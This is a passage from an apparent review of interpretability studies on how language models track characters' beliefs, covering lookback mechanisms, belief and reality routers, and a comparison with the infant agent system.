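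A general resource can also depend on a very small part of a model. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) reports that changing as little as 0.001 per cent of a model's parameters (70,000 in a model with 7 billion) significantly affected its theory of mind. The changes worked by disrupting positional encoding, which represents where each word comes in the text. Almost any reading task needs this information, so the small number of parameters is not evidence of a social system.

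### How language models track a character's belief

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied step by step how models track characters' beliefs, mainly in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a jar with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds, and the correct answer is "unknown" if that character did not see it being filled.

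The researchers proposed that the model gives each character, object and drink a label that marks its order in the story. The model stores the labels of the character and the object together with the drink. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model uses their labels to find the label "second drink", then looks back to the second drink and retrieves the word "coffee". They call this a lookback.

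Researchers tested this proposal by copying the model's activity from one story into another. Suppose the answer in the original story is "coffee", the second drink, and the answer in the other story is "tea", the first drink. If the model has already retrieved the word, copying its activity from the other story into the original should change the answer to "tea". If it has found only the label, the copied activity should mean "first drink", and the answer should become "beer", the first drink in the original story.

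Copying activity at the last word of the prompt between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", and copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea". "Beer" is especially good evidence because it is the wrong answer to both stories and the researchers had predicted it. The experiments used 80 stories that the model had originally answered correctly.

The model needs an additional step when one character can see what the other does. The researchers took stories where the character was not watching, copied activity from a version where the character was watching, and checked whether the answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. Between layers 10 and 23, copying the activity for the sentence about who can see whom was enough to change the answer. After layer 31, copying the activity for the question and answer was enough. Between layers 24 and 31, neither worked alone, but copying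 both did. This suggests that the model uses the question to look back at the sentence about visibility.

Most of this process does not seem specific to minds. The model uses the character as one of the labels for finding the drink, and earlier studies found similar labels when models tracked ordinary objects and their properties. This would help explain why disabling theory-of-mind units also affected the box task. The visibility step is a better candidate for a social mechanism, but a fair test would include stories without observers, such as one in which the contents of a tank depend on whether a pipe connects it to another.

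#### Separating belief from reality

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, tested whether a model stores beliefs separately from facts. For example, a story might say that Anna believes a cup is blue when it is red. They trained a small subspace so that copying its contents from another story changed the model's answer about Anna's belief. Copying the same subspace also changed answers about the cup's real colour, with 87 to 95 per cent of its full effect. The model therefore appears to store a colour in one subspace, whether the colour is believed or real.

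A separate part, which Steele and colleagues call a router, determines which colour the model outputs. They found one router for belief and another for reality. Each could switch the model's answer to the corresponding colour in every test, while the wrong router produced at most 28 per cent of the intended effect. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the belief router reduced correct answers about beliefs from 96 per cent to zero, and removing the reality router reduced correct answers about reality from 100 to 2 per cent. Removing a mismatched router or a random subspace of the same size had little effect.

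This is a clear double dissociation, but it separates questions about beliefs from questions about reality, not agents from objects. A companion paper, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026), reports that a subspace trained on one kind of non-actual context, such as beliefs, fiction, counterfactuals or the past, also controlled the others. The effect was 0.71 to 0.89 across model families, where 1 is full transfer. The paper concludes that belief is not specially separated from the other contexts.

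The model may therefore handle "Anna believes the cup is blue" much as it handles "In the painting, the cup is blue", although paintings have no minds. This comparison used models of about 3 billion parameters, and its standard examples stated each belief outright. A larger model that has to infer a belief from what a character saw might also need mechanisms that sentences about paintings don't require.

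A probe alone would have been misleading here too. In layers 1 to 28 of one model, a probe on the words for the two colours classified each colour as coming from the belief or the fact with perfect accuracy. Yet the subspace that controlled the reported colour had nearly the same effect on both kinds of answer.

### Comparing the results with the infant agent system

None of these studies has found a part of a network that matches the infant agent system. To do so, researchers would have to show that a single part responds to goal-directed motion without faces or bodies, that it tolerates discontinuous paths, and that the network can represent inanimate objects without that part.

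The most important missing result is how networks respond to goal-directed motion. The language models were given descriptions, and the pictures of animals and vehicles were still. The macaque comparison used moving scenes but tested only the direction of motion. A suitable experiment would also need a control like the rod in the infant studies.

Tolerance of discontinuous paths also appears to be untested, but the infant evidence for it is too weak to make it a strict requirement. Testing whether the part of the network allows a figure to start moving without being touched would be more informative, because the infant evidence for that is better.

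We have only partial evidence on whether networks can represent inanimate objects without the parts they use to represent agents. The mismatched-router control suggests that a model can report a cup's real colour without its belief router, but models seem to use similar mechanisms for paintings and other contexts without minds. The units that Tsvilodub and colleagues selected for theory of mind seem less specific to agents, since models also need them to keep track of what is in a box.

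The complete test would also require a video network that does well on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark. V-JEPA and similar models still seem to have no published scores on it.
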